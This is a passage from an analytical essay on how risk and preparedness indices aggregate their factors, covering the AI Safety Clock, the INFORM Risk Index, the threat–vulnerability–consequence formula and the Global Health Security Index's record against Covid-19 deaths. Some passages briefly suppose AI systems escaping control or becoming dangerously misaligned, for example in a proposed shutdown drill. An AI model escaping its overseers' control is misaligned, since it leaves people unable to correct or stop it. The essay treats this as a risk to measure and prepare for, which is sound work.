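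IMD dismisses most such estimates as speculation, but each is at least the probability of a named event. The clock's midnight has had several meanings. At the launch it was the point when uncontrolled AI could inflict significant harm, in Wade's article it was a tipping point for existential risk, and by 2025 it was the moment when AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. At the launch, Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity* listed harms ranging from disrupted social networks to direct threats to human life. An index of catastrophic risk would have to separate these, because a disrupted social network can recover.

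IMD could fix much of this without giving up the clock or adopting a formula. It could publish each expert's reading anonymously, along with how many minutes each factor and each change in oversight added or removed. The public would still see a single time, and governments could see what changes would move the clock.

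## The INFORM Risk Index: multiplying hazard, vulnerability and weak response

IMD's reasoning about its clock suggests that the factors multiply, but IMD gives no formula. The INFORM Risk Index multiplies its factors and comes with a published formula and a spreadsheet showing every step. It rates 191 countries on their risk of a humanitarian crisis or disaster that could overwhelm their own ability to respond.

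The European Commission and a group of United Nations and humanitarian agencies started INFORM in 2014. According to INFORM, the UN Development Programme has coordinated the project since January 2026, and the Joint Research Centre leads the scientific work. The IMF's *Climate-Driven INFORM Risk Indicator* applies the same three dimensions to climate hazards alone.

### Turning a protection into a lack

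INFORM's *Methodology* divides risk into three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10:

- **Hazard and exposure** is the probability that people will be in the way of a natural hazard, such as an earthquake, flood or epidemic, or a human one, mainly armed conflict.
- **Vulnerability** is how easily a crisis would harm the population, judged by poverty, inequality, hunger and the number of displaced people.
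- **Lack of coping capacity** is the weakness of the institutions and infrastructure that would deal with the crisis.

Coping capacity protects a country, so INFORM reverses it. More doctors, better roads and a more effective government all lower the third score. After that step, a higher number means more danger on all three dimensions, and INFORM can combine them:

risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

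The cube root of the product puts the result back on the scale from 0 to 10. If hazard, vulnerability or weak response scores zero, so does the risk. A country that never has cyclones has no cyclone risk, and in theory neither does a country with perfect defences against them.

INFORM (2018) gave Haiti 5.7 for hazard and exposure, 5.8 for vulnerability and 7.4 for lack of coping capacity. The product is 244.6, and its cube root is 6.25, which matches the published score of 6.3. The arithmetic mean is 6.30, so the choice of formula makes almost no difference for Haiti, though it would matter if the three scores were further apart. The next table changes only Haiti's score for lack of coping capacity.

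| Lack of coping capacity | Cube root of the product | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 (actual) | 6.25 | 6.30 |
| 4.0 | 5.09 | 5.17 |
| 1.0 | 3.21 | 4.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.83 |

Multiplying also lets one factor change the effect of another. Cutting Haiti's lack of coping capacity from 7.4 to 6.4 lowers its risk by 0.30 points. If Haiti's hazard score were 1.0 instead of 5.7, the same improvement would lower the risk by only 0.17. With an arithmetic mean, it would lower the risk by 0.33 in both cases. The product makes more sense, because a better emergency service should matter more where there are more emergencies.

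Because the three dimensions remain visible, readers can also see why a total changed. INFORM's *Results and data* shows that crisis risk rose worldwide between the 2016 and 2025 editions, even though countries became better at coping, because conflict, displacement and greater exposure to hazards outweighed the improvement. In Asia, where coping improved and poverty fell, risk went down.

### One severe hazard is enough

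INFORM uses geometric means differently below the top level. According to *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024), the index's makers first reverse the scores so that low numbers mean more risk, then take the geometric mean, then reverse the result.

Suppose a country scores 8 on natural hazards and 2 on human ones. The plain geometric mean is 4.0 and the arithmetic mean is 5.0. INFORM's method gives 5.8, because it takes the geometric mean of reversed scores, which gives more weight to the worse hazard. The reversed scores run from 1 to 10 to avoid zeros. This method suits hazards, since an earthquake can cause a disaster in a country with no conflict.

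The audit describes the reversal as if it applied to every geometric mean, but Haiti's figures suggest that INFORM multiplies the three dimensions directly. Reversing them first would have given Haiti 6.4 instead of 6.3. Multiplying them directly is defensible too, because different hazards are separate routes to a disaster, while hazard, vulnerability and weak response have to come together to produce one.

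Multiplying the three scores gives countries with uneven scores a lower risk than an arithmetic mean would. In the 2024 edition, Japan had the highest natural hazard score in the world, 8.3, but its overall risk score was only 2.3. The United States was in the "high" class for hazard and exposure, but its overall score was 3.2 because it scored low on vulnerability and very low on lack of coping capacity.

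### How robust the scores are

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recomputed the 2024 edition 5,000 times. They varied the weights by up to a quarter in either direction, filled data gaps in different ways, and changed the constant that INFORM adds to avoid zeros. These are some of the results, with the range containing the middle 90% of each country's recomputed scores.

| Country | Published score | Range |
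|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 8.7 | 8.4–9.3 |
| Philippines | 5.3 | 5.2–6.1 |
| Ukraine | 5.1 | 4.7–6.0 |
| Japan | 2.3 | 2.3–3.3 |
| Singapore | 0.7 | 0.7–0.9 |

Of the 191 countries, only nine had a range wider than one point, and 17 usually fell into a different risk class from the published one. China and Cuba, for example, moved from low to medium. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek concluded that the index is robust.

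That conclusion is limited because every version used a geometric mean, so the test could not show how much the ranking depends on multiplying. The auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI tried both kinds of mean, and switching between them moved countries more than almost anything else. Japan's published INFORM score is also at the bottom of its range, which suggests that the recomputed versions treated uneven countries more harshly than INFORM does. INFORM's auditors also work for the Joint Research Centre, which leads the index's science.

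The three dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Vulnerability and lack of coping capacity correlate at 0.77, and hazard correlates with them at 0.59 and 0.48. But conflict dominates the hazard dimension, and a country's exposure to earthquakes or tsunamis has almost no correlation with its final score. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest remedies such as giving the neglected hazards more weight, moving epidemics into the vulnerability dimension, or counting only each country's three worst hazards.

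Moving epidemics would improve the statistics, but it makes little sense to count a danger as one of the weaknesses that make it worse. Counting the worst three hazards is a better idea for an index of danger. There is no reason to expect hazards to go together, since, as the auditors point out, landlocked countries don't have coastal floods. The same would be true of AI. A country where AI-assisted bioterrorism is a serious possibility need not also be one where a laboratory might lose control of a system, and a low correlation between the two risks would be no reason to drop either.

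A country's rank can depend heavily on which hazards an index includes. The Philippines ranks 46th of 191 in the 2026 INFORM index, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). It ranked first of 193 that year in the World Risk Index, which German institutes publish and which covers only natural hazards (Xinhua's *Philippines tops global disaster-risk ranking* (2026)). Both indices combine hazard with society's weaknesses.

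Comparisons over time also need care. The Philippines scored 5.3 in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from joint 29th to 46th and from the "high" class to "medium". Either many other countries became riskier or INFORM changed its data and class boundaries, and probably both. INFORM had already planned to replace two of its conflict indicators after 2024.

### Whether the scores anticipate crises

The audit did not compare the index with later crises. INFORM (2026) also rates the severity of existing crises from 1 to 10, which would make a comparison possible.

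High risk scores alone are weak evidence that the index can predict crises. Myanmar and Mali scored 7.1 and 6.8 in the 2024 edition, both in the "very high" class, but they were already at war when INFORM compiled it, so their scores partly reflected existing crises.

The index looks worse in two other cases. The 2024 edition, which INFORM published in 2023, gave Palestine 3.7, the same score as Vietnam and Kiribati. Palestine's vulnerability was high, but INFORM put its hazard and exposure in the "low" class. The war in Gaza began in October 2023 and became one of the worst humanitarian crises in the world. Ukraine, by then in its second year of full-scale war, scored 5.1 in the same edition, level with Guatemala and Tanzania.

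One missed war doesn't refute an index of probabilities, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A proper test would compare how often crises followed high and low scores, across every country and edition. But Palestine does show a weakness of multiplication, because a factor that is too low by mistake drags down the whole score, however high the others are. If Palestine's hazard score had been four times as high, its total would have been about 1.6 times as high, or 5.9. An index of AI danger could be too low for the same reason if a developer kept its AI's capability secret.

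### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies use a close relative of INFORM's formula for deliberate attacks:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might attack and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weak points that would let an attack succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. The US Department of Homeland Security used such methods to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorism.

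Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised the formula's use for terrorism in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat x Vulnerability x Consequence"* (2008). One of his objections is that it ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose that half of a country's people live in a region where hazard and vulnerability are both 0.9, and the other half in a region where both are 0.1. The products are 0.81 and 0.01, so the average risk is 0.41. A national index that averages first gets 0.5 for hazard and 0.5 for vulnerability, and its product is 0.25. The general rule is

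average of (H × V) = average of H × average of V + covariance of H and V

Here the covariance, which measures how far the two move together, is 0.16, exactly the amount the formula misses. If the more dangerous region were the better protected one, the true average would be 0.09, and the formula would overstate the risk. With three factors that are all 0.9 in one region and all 0.1 in the other, the true average is 0.365, but the product of the averages is 0.125, about a third as much.

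INFORM multiplies each country's own figures, so the correlations in its data do not by themselves make any country's score wrong. An error does arise when a country's poorest people also live in its most dangerous places, which is common. The same error would arise if someone computed a world score from the world averages of the three dimensions.

Cox's other main objection concerns terrorists, who, unlike earthquakes, may look for the weakest target. In an invented example, a successful attack on either of two targets, A and B, would cause a loss of 100, and each attack has a 50% chance of success. Intelligence suggests an 80% chance that the next attack will be on A and a 20% chance that it will be on B. For the same money, the defender can either halve A's vulnerability or reduce the vulnerability of both targets by a quarter. The table shows the expected loss.

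| Defence | If the attacker's plans stay the same | If the attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| All on A | 30 | 50 |
| Split evenly | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Following the formula means spending everything on A, which achieves nothing if the attacker notices and switches to B. Cox argued that analysts should model the attacker's best response to each possible defence instead of treating the threat as a fixed number. He also objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that risks calculated separately for each target cannot simply be added up.

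### What defenders of the formula can answer

Defining the factors conditionally answers the objection from correlation. Let threat be the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds *if it happens*, and consequence the average loss *if it succeeds*. By the ordinary rules of probability, the product is then the exact expected loss for that attack, even if the factors depend on each other. An analyst can calculate it separately for each region or scenario and average the results, which gives 0.41 in the example above. This takes more work and requires data for each region or scenario.

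Using conditional probabilities doesn't resolve the objection about attackers. They can describe today's risk correctly and still lead to bad decisions, because a new defence changes the probability of each attack. The product remains useful for assessing risk from an adversary only if someone re-estimates the threat after every change in defence.

In its 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, a US National Research Council committee accepted that risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected simply multiplying them for terrorism, where the three are not independent. It was much more comfortable with multiplying them for natural disasters. INFORM falls somewhere between these two cases because it covers both floods, which don't adapt to defences, and armed groups, which do.

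An arithmetic mean would avoid the covariance problem, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But using one means assuming that the factors never interact, which is a larger mistake if weak oversight makes a capable system more dangerous.

### The same scheme for AI

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on catastrophic threats, applied the scheme to AI with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It drew on workshops with more than 300 people about biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. Its summary for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, calls risk a function of the three parts. The full report, *Converging Risks* (2026), multiplies them but warns that this is a heuristic, because attackers adapt, defences shift vulnerabilities, and consequences influence what people do next.

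Capability belongs mainly under threat, because the federation defines threat by what actors intend and are able to do. Adoption belongs mainly under vulnerability, which includes weaknesses in how institutions adopt AI. Oversight belongs there too, reversed like INFORM's coping capacity so that weaker oversight raises the score. This table, based on the federation's discussion, shows how each also affects the other parts.

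| | Capability | Adoption | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Gives attackers better tools, and may produce AI systems that are threats themselves | Puts tools in more hands | Restricts access to dangerous models and protects them from theft |
| Vulnerability | Helps defenders find flaws, but makes systems harder to understand | Makes essential services depend on AI | Tests systems before and after use |
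| Consequence | Speeds up events and leaves less time to react | Lets failures spread between connected systems | Provides incident reports, crisis plans and backups |

Anyone turning this into an index would have to decide how many times to count each factor. If threat and consequence both rose in proportion to capability, doubling capability would quadruple the product, but an index that counted capability only under threat would show a doubling. The table also allows for capability to raise or lower risk, since the same AI can increase the threat when an attacker uses it and reduce vulnerability when a defender does.

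The simplest version copies INFORM and takes the cube root of capability × adoption × (1 − oversight). For the three invented countries from the first section, this gives 0.60 for P, the AI power with fairly strong oversight; 0.62 for Q, the moderate user with little oversight; and 0.33 for R. Q now scores slightly higher than P, though the gap is too small to mean much, whereas the arithmetic mean put P higher, at 0.67 to 0.63. The formula counts adoption only as exposure.

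This version is even less suited to catastrophic risk, because it does not measure how large the harm could be. Adding a severity score from 0 to 10 would not be enough. INFORM caps extreme values so that a few outliers do not squeeze the other countries' scores together, which is sensible for comparing cyclones. But if severity were capped in the same way, a disaster that kills a hundred thousand people and one that kills most of humanity could both score 10.

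Cox's objections apply especially to AI. The federation notes that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur, because poor oversight of a powerful system could let it escape control and become a threat itself. The factors also probably move together across possible futures. If AI progress is fast, systems will be more capable, companies will be under more pressure to adopt them, and regulators will have less time to prepare. If it is slow, all three dangers shrink. Experts who forecast each factor separately and multiply their average forecasts would then understate the risk, possibly by a lot. It would be better to estimate the product for a fast future and for a slow one, then average the two.

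## The Global Health Security Index: a preparedness ranking tested by a pandemic

INFORM's auditors did not compare its scores with later crises, but many researchers have done so for the Global Health Security Index. This index scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019. Covid-19 emerged about two months later and spread to nearly every country, testing the index in a way that no AI index has been tested.

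### How the United States came first

The first edition of the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) used 140 questions, most of which analysts could answer with yes or no from public documents. The answers feed into 34 indicators in six categories. A panel of 21 experts set the weights, and a country's total is the weighted sum. The table shows the top two countries and New Zealand, which tied for 35th place.

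| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| International norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| **Total** | | **83.5** | **77.9** | **54.0** |

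A higher score means better preparedness in every category, so a high score for risk environment means a country is stable and well governed, with few weaknesses that would make an outbreak worse.

The average total was only 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, credits the index with showing that the world in general was not ready, but not with predicting which countries would cope.

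The United States scored higher than New Zealand in all six categories, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order. Changing the aggregation rule could not reverse it either. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* recomputed the index with geometric and harmonic means, but neither can put New Zealand ahead, nor can ranking countries by their lowest category score. Yet New Zealand had fewer deaths during the pandemic than would be expected in a normal year, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, while the United States had many more.

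### Early results that pointed the wrong way

By late 2021 the United States had recorded more than 700,000 Covid-19 deaths, the most of any country. Patel and Sridhar (2021) pointed out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that the United Kingdom had recorded seven times the 20,000 deaths that its government's chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome". Small countries look better on total deaths, so most researchers compared deaths per head.

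Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, correlated the 2019 scores with recorded deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. For scores from the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's (WHO) programme for assessing countries' readiness for health emergencies, it was 0.37. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82. Two indices can therefore agree closely even when neither predicts an outcome, which is a reason not to read much into the 0.93 correlation between Oxford's and the IMF's AI indices.

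In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 OECD countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered as of 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The rank correlation between these results and the index was −0.41, meaning that countries with better preparedness ranks tended to do worse.

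The outcome measure was also a composite index. It rewarded testing but penalised the cases that testing uncovered, so Luxembourg came second for tests and last for cases. Its data put the recovery rate at 0.39% in Norway and 124% in New Zealand, which must reflect faults in reporting. Without the recovery ranks, Norway would rise from 26th to a tie for 12th, although the United States and the United Kingdom would still be among the last five.

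### How the direction reversed

Recorded deaths depend on how well a country copes with a pandemic, how well it counts its dead and how old its people are. The last two are confounders, meaning that they affect recorded deaths and also vary with the index score, so they can make a good index look bad.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 75 | 40 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
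| Share of Covid-19 deaths recorded | 90% | 25% |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 | 146 | 26 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 162 | 104 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 216 | 69 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The expected deaths come from applying the same death rates to both countries, 20 per 100,000 for people under 65 and 1,000 per 100,000 for older people. On recorded deaths, A looks more than five times worse than B. Counting the missing deaths narrows the gap, but A still looks worse. A, the better-prepared country, does better than B only after adjusting for age, when its ratio of deaths to expected deaths is half of B's.

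Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting, they used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what a normal year would bring, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at American rates:

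ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at age i × the country's population at age i)

Before the age correction, the index's correlation with excess deaths per head was +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the correction it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. After adjustment for income per person, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

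Adjusting for age matters less in some comparisons. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it hardly changed the ranking of a selected group of countries, with rank correlations above 0.95 between the adjusted and unadjusted lists. The adjustment probably matters most in comparisons of old, rich countries with young, poor ones, like the one Ledesma and colleagues made.

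Travel and timing are confounders too. Rich countries with many international flights score well on the index, and the virus reached them early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, measured the correlation between score and deaths per head across a group of major EU countries plus the United Kingdom. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

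The link between index scores and deaths also depended on geography. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarizing their own research in *The Global Health Security Index*, report that 10 more points on the index predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 in 142 non-island countries and territories. They found no such link for 47 islands, perhaps because an island can close its borders even if its health system is weak.

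### How far to trust the corrected result

The result from Ledesma and colleagues depends on whose death estimates they use. Their main source was the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the link between total score and deaths disappeared. Only a higher score in the risk environment category was associated with fewer deaths in all three sources.

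For countries scoring below 40, the American institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely more on officially reported deaths, which are far too low in many poor countries. A study in Zambia that tested bodies for Covid-19 suggested about ten times as many deaths from the disease as the official count. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the main finding depends on the countries with the worst death records.

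*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the institute's method. It reports full death records for only 74 countries and territories, and a statistical model supplied figures for most of the others. If such a model predicts deaths partly from a country's wealth or health system, some of the link that researchers later find may come from the model itself. Several of Ledesma's co-authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, co-led the index.

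In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used recorded deaths instead of modelled estimates, limiting their study to 59 countries with complete monthly records. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies scored 58 on average, compared with 47 for emerging ones, and had fewer excess deaths. Much of the apparent effect of preparedness was therefore a difference between richer and poorer countries.

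Jang and colleagues had few countries in each group, mostly well-off ones, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Ledesma and colleagues still found a link after adjusting for income in a much larger sample, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that the index has some relation to how countries coped, but that a good part of it reflects general wealth and competence. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the score explains only about 15% of the variation between countries.

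### Leadership, trust and the 2021 edition

Even after correcting for age, the United States, at the top of the ranking, had only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting policies between states, mixed public messages and early rules that delayed testing. The country had scored 98.2 for detection and had excellent laboratories, but its own rules stopped it from using them quickly. Ledesma and colleagues credit New Zealand's success partly to strong leadership and clear communication.

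The index has no indicator for how leaders will act in a crisis. It includes public confidence in government, but in the category with the lowest weight in 2019. Even in the 2021 edition, that measure is only about 0.6% of the total if the items in its group count equally. Government effectiveness had one of the strongest correlations with death ratios, at −0.60, compared with −0.14 for laboratory strength. Rose, Paterra and colleagues, who included members of the index's own team, examined whether the 2019 edition contained the right variables, and the summary on the project's website, GHS Index, points to politics and governance.

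The second edition, described in Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), has 171 questions and a new indicator for contact tracing. Countries can now earn partial credit for a plan that covers only one disease. The six categories have equal weights because experts no longer agreed on what mattered most, and because the two areas they considered the lightest-weighted, health systems and the risk environment, had proved very important. The 2019 weight for health systems was actually slightly above average. Averaging the 2019 category scores equally leaves the United States first, with 83.1, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.2. The United States came first again in 2021, with 75.9 points.

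Revising an index after a disaster risks fitting it to that disaster. Contact tracing mattered for Covid-19 but would help less against a disease that spreads before anyone can trace it. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results from the 2019 and 2021 editions, so the revision did not make the index noticeably better at explaining deaths.

Some objections apply to both editions. Economist Impact uses only public documents, so a country that keeps its biosecurity rules secret loses points. The 2019 scores correlated at 0.78 with a United Nations index of online government services but at only 0.44 with income per person, and Cameron and colleagues accept that publishing more online probably raises a country's score. Governments could correct the 2021 data before publication, but only 19 of 195 replied. *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems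 resilience* reports complaints that indicators such as biosecurity suit rich countries better. *Casualties of preparedness* argues that better indicators and more data would not have helped, because the index treats health security too narrowly, as a matter of technical infrastructure.

Economist Impact responds that the index measures capacities and is not a predictive tool, since political decisions, the type of disease and chance all affect what happens. That is fair, but a preparedness ranking is of little use to a government unless better-prepared countries usually do better.

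### What AI indices can borrow from these tests

Makers of AI readiness indices could make the same comparison within income groups without waiting for a disaster. Mandon's results for the IMF index suggest that these indices may have the same problem. An index adds little to a table of national income if it doesn't show how similarly rich countries differ in, for example, their handling of AI failures.

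Any test of an AI index against outcomes would also need to adjust for how much each country uses AI, as the Covid-19 comparisons do for age. Heavy use of AI exposes a country to more harm, just as an older population does in a pandemic. The test should therefore compare the harm that occurred with the harm expected from that much use. Whoever runs it should choose the outcome and the date in advance, because the Covid-19 studies show that a different choice can reverse the result.

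AI researchers cannot yet calculate the expected harm. Ledesma and colleagues could use death rates by age because doctors had already seen many patients. Nobody has comparable rates for AI catastrophes, or knows which country characteristics would affect the harm as age did in the pandemic.

Covid-19 also struck almost every country within months, so researchers could compare nearly 200 results. A catastrophe from AI might begin in one laboratory and harm every country regardless of its score, which would leave little variation to explain. If it were severe enough, this test of the index would also come too late to be useful. The pandemic was still only one event with one virus, so it is weaker evidence of how the index would do in the next pandemic than the number of countries suggests.

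### Partial tests

Smaller, more frequent events can provide a weaker test of an index. Before the pandemic, countries that scored higher on the health index tended to have fewer deaths from communicable diseases. *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index* describes a validation study that found the index sound on this kind of evidence but weak on threats that people create. An AI index could similarly predict everyday failures well but deliberate attacks or loss of control poorly.

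Incident records are the obvious AI equivalent of recorded Covid-19 deaths, but both depend on reporting. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* found that, of all the index's scores, the detection score best explained deaths missing from official counts in the first wave. How well a country detects outbreaks therefore affects the evidence that researchers use to judge it. An AI version of excess deaths might compare total losses to fraud, or total hours of hospital computer failure, with the trend before AI came into wide use. This would avoid counting individual incidents, although other causes would also affect the totals.

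Detection speed is another partial outcome. Haider and colleagues measured the days from 31 December 2019 to the first confirmed case in each of the 26 countries that found one by 20 February. The median was 26 days in the best-prepared group, 30 in the middle group and 27 in the least-prepared group, which had only two countries. Air links with China explained most of the differences after the researchers excluded Nepal as an outlier. A regulator's speed in finding a faulty AI system would need a similar adjustment for how many such systems are in use.

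Response exercises are the most direct test that does not require a disaster. Cameron and colleagues recommended that countries hold them every year and publish reviews afterwards. One of their questions is whether there is public evidence that a country's emergency centre started a response within 120 minutes of an alert, in an exercise or a real event, during the past year. Few countries publish this. Ledesma and colleagues found that the death ratio had a correlation of −0.03 with that indicator and −0.12 with exercising response plans, and neither was statistically significant. A score of zero often means that analysts found no document, so these results are weak evidence that exercises do not help.

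Economist Impact concedes that public documents cannot show the average time between detecting an emergency and starting to respond. To measure this for AI, a government could hold an unannounced drill in which a developer reports that a model has escaped its control, then time how long officials take to reach the right people and order a shutdown. A similar pandemic drill in 2019 might have revealed that American rules would delay testing, but only if its designers had thought to include a new virus with no approved test.

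## Which aggregation rule fits which question

The Global Health Security Index adds its category scores, INFORM multiplies its dimensions, and IMD sets its AI Safety Clock by judgement. The table below compares them with the AI indices. A higher score means more danger for the AI Safety Clock and INFORM, and better performance for the other indices.

| Index | What raises the score | What lowers it | Rule | Compensation | Known robustness test |
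|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | Capability, investment, government plans | No factor | Weighted sum | Full | Random weights |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Capability, adoption, oversight | No pillar | Weighted sum | Full | None |
| AI Preparedness Index | Infrastructure, skills, economic integration, rules | Costly internet access | Average | Full | Statistical weights |
| AGILE Index | Capability, oversight, public trust | Recorded incidents | Average | Full | None |
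| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Safety institutions, laws, research | Recorded incidents | Pillar weights unpublished | Probably full | None |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Policies, civil society, rule of law | Unacceptable uses by the government | Weighted sum × penalty | Nearly full | 47 versions, same penalty in all |
| AI Safety Index | Good safety practice | Serious incidents, broken promises | Average of grades | Full | None |
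| AI Safety Clock | Capability, reach into the world | Effective oversight | Judgement | Unknown | Impossible without a formula |
| INFORM Risk Index | Hazards, vulnerability | Coping capacity | Cube root of a product | Partial | 5,000 versions, all multiplying |
| Global Health Security Index | Preparedness, stability | Political and social weaknesses | Weighted sum | Full | Other means, Covid-19 deaths |

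The AI Safety Clock is the only AI index here that counts capability as a danger, and the only one without a formula. None of the robustness tests varied the direction of a factor.

### Seven rules for the same three countries

Three invented countries show how much the rule can matter. P is an AI power, Q uses AI moderately with little oversight, and R has hardly any AI. The danger factors are capability, adoption (counted as raising danger) and weak oversight (1 minus the oversight score). Their values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for P; 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for Q; and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 for R.

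| Rule | P | Q | R | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 | P |
| Product of the three factors | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.036 | Q |
| Smallest factor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Q |
| Largest factor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | P and R |
| Capability minus oversight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Q |
| Capability divided by oversight | 1.29 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Q |
| Pairwise wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |

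The disagreement comes from the data as well as the rules. Adeleke and colleagues, who audited the Global Index on Responsible AI, point out that if one country is ahead of another on every pillar, which they call "absolute dominance", no method can change which ranks higher. On readiness, P dominates Q and Q dominates R. On danger, no country dominates any other, because P has the most capability and R has the weakest oversight. Every danger ranking of the three therefore depends on a judgement about how the factors combine.

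### When every factor is necessary, and when one is enough

The product and the minimum both fit a harm that needs every factor at once, such as a disaster that requires a capable system, widespread reliance on it and a failure of oversight. If any of the three is absent, both rules give zero.

The minimum and the product give governments different incentives. Q's smallest danger factor is its capability, at 0.5. If Q raised its oversight from 0.2 to 0.5, the product would fall from 0.240 to 0.150, but the minimum would stay at 0.5 and the government would get no credit. The minimum is useful for finding the bottleneck, because the score changes only when the smallest factor does. The product is better for measuring progress, because improving any factor lowers it.

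The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If three factors all have a true value of 0.5 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the smallest of the three measurements averages about 0.42. A danger index that used the minimum would therefore tend to understate the risk in countries whose factors are nearly equal. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) notes a related problem, that a standard way of calculating margins of error breaks down when two components tie for the lowest score.

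Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, treat the minimum, the mean and the maximum as points on one scale, with a "pessimism parameter" that sets the position on it. They sort the scores from highest to lowest, multiply each by a weight for its position, and add the results. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the first position gives the maximum. They argue that anyone who publishes a total should state where on this scale it lies.

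A test on a public leaderboard ranked 54 language models on ten tasks, first by each model's average score and then by its lowest score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, yet their top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. Two versions of an index can therefore be highly correlated and still put entirely different models at the top.

Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum for safety-critical evaluation, but they are combining measures of quality, where a higher score is better. On a danger scale the effect of the minimum reverses, as it does for the geometric mean, and the strictest rule is the maximum.

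They also suggest how to choose a rule for a set of measures. If a failure on one measure undermines the meaning of another, they call the measures serial and use the minimum by default. For example, a coherent answer is still wrong if its facts are false. An AI law and its enforcement are also serial. If the measures can fail independently, they call the measures parallel, and combining them can give credit for redundancy. Two teams that test a model separately are parallel safeguards because either might find a flaw that the other missed.

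The maximum fits when one factor alone is enough to cause harm. It makes little sense for capability, adoption and weak oversight. Under that rule, country R ties with country P as the most dangerous only because R has weak oversight of the little AI it uses. The rule works better across separate hazards, such as bioterrorism and loss of control.

But the maximum ignores every hazard except the worst. Suppose the chances of three independent kinds of catastrophe are 0.4, 0 and 0 in one country and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in another. The maximum ranks the first country as more dangerous. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

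1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

which is 0.4 for the first country and 0.66 for the second. A sensible index of catastrophic risk could use the product within each hazard and this formula across hazards.

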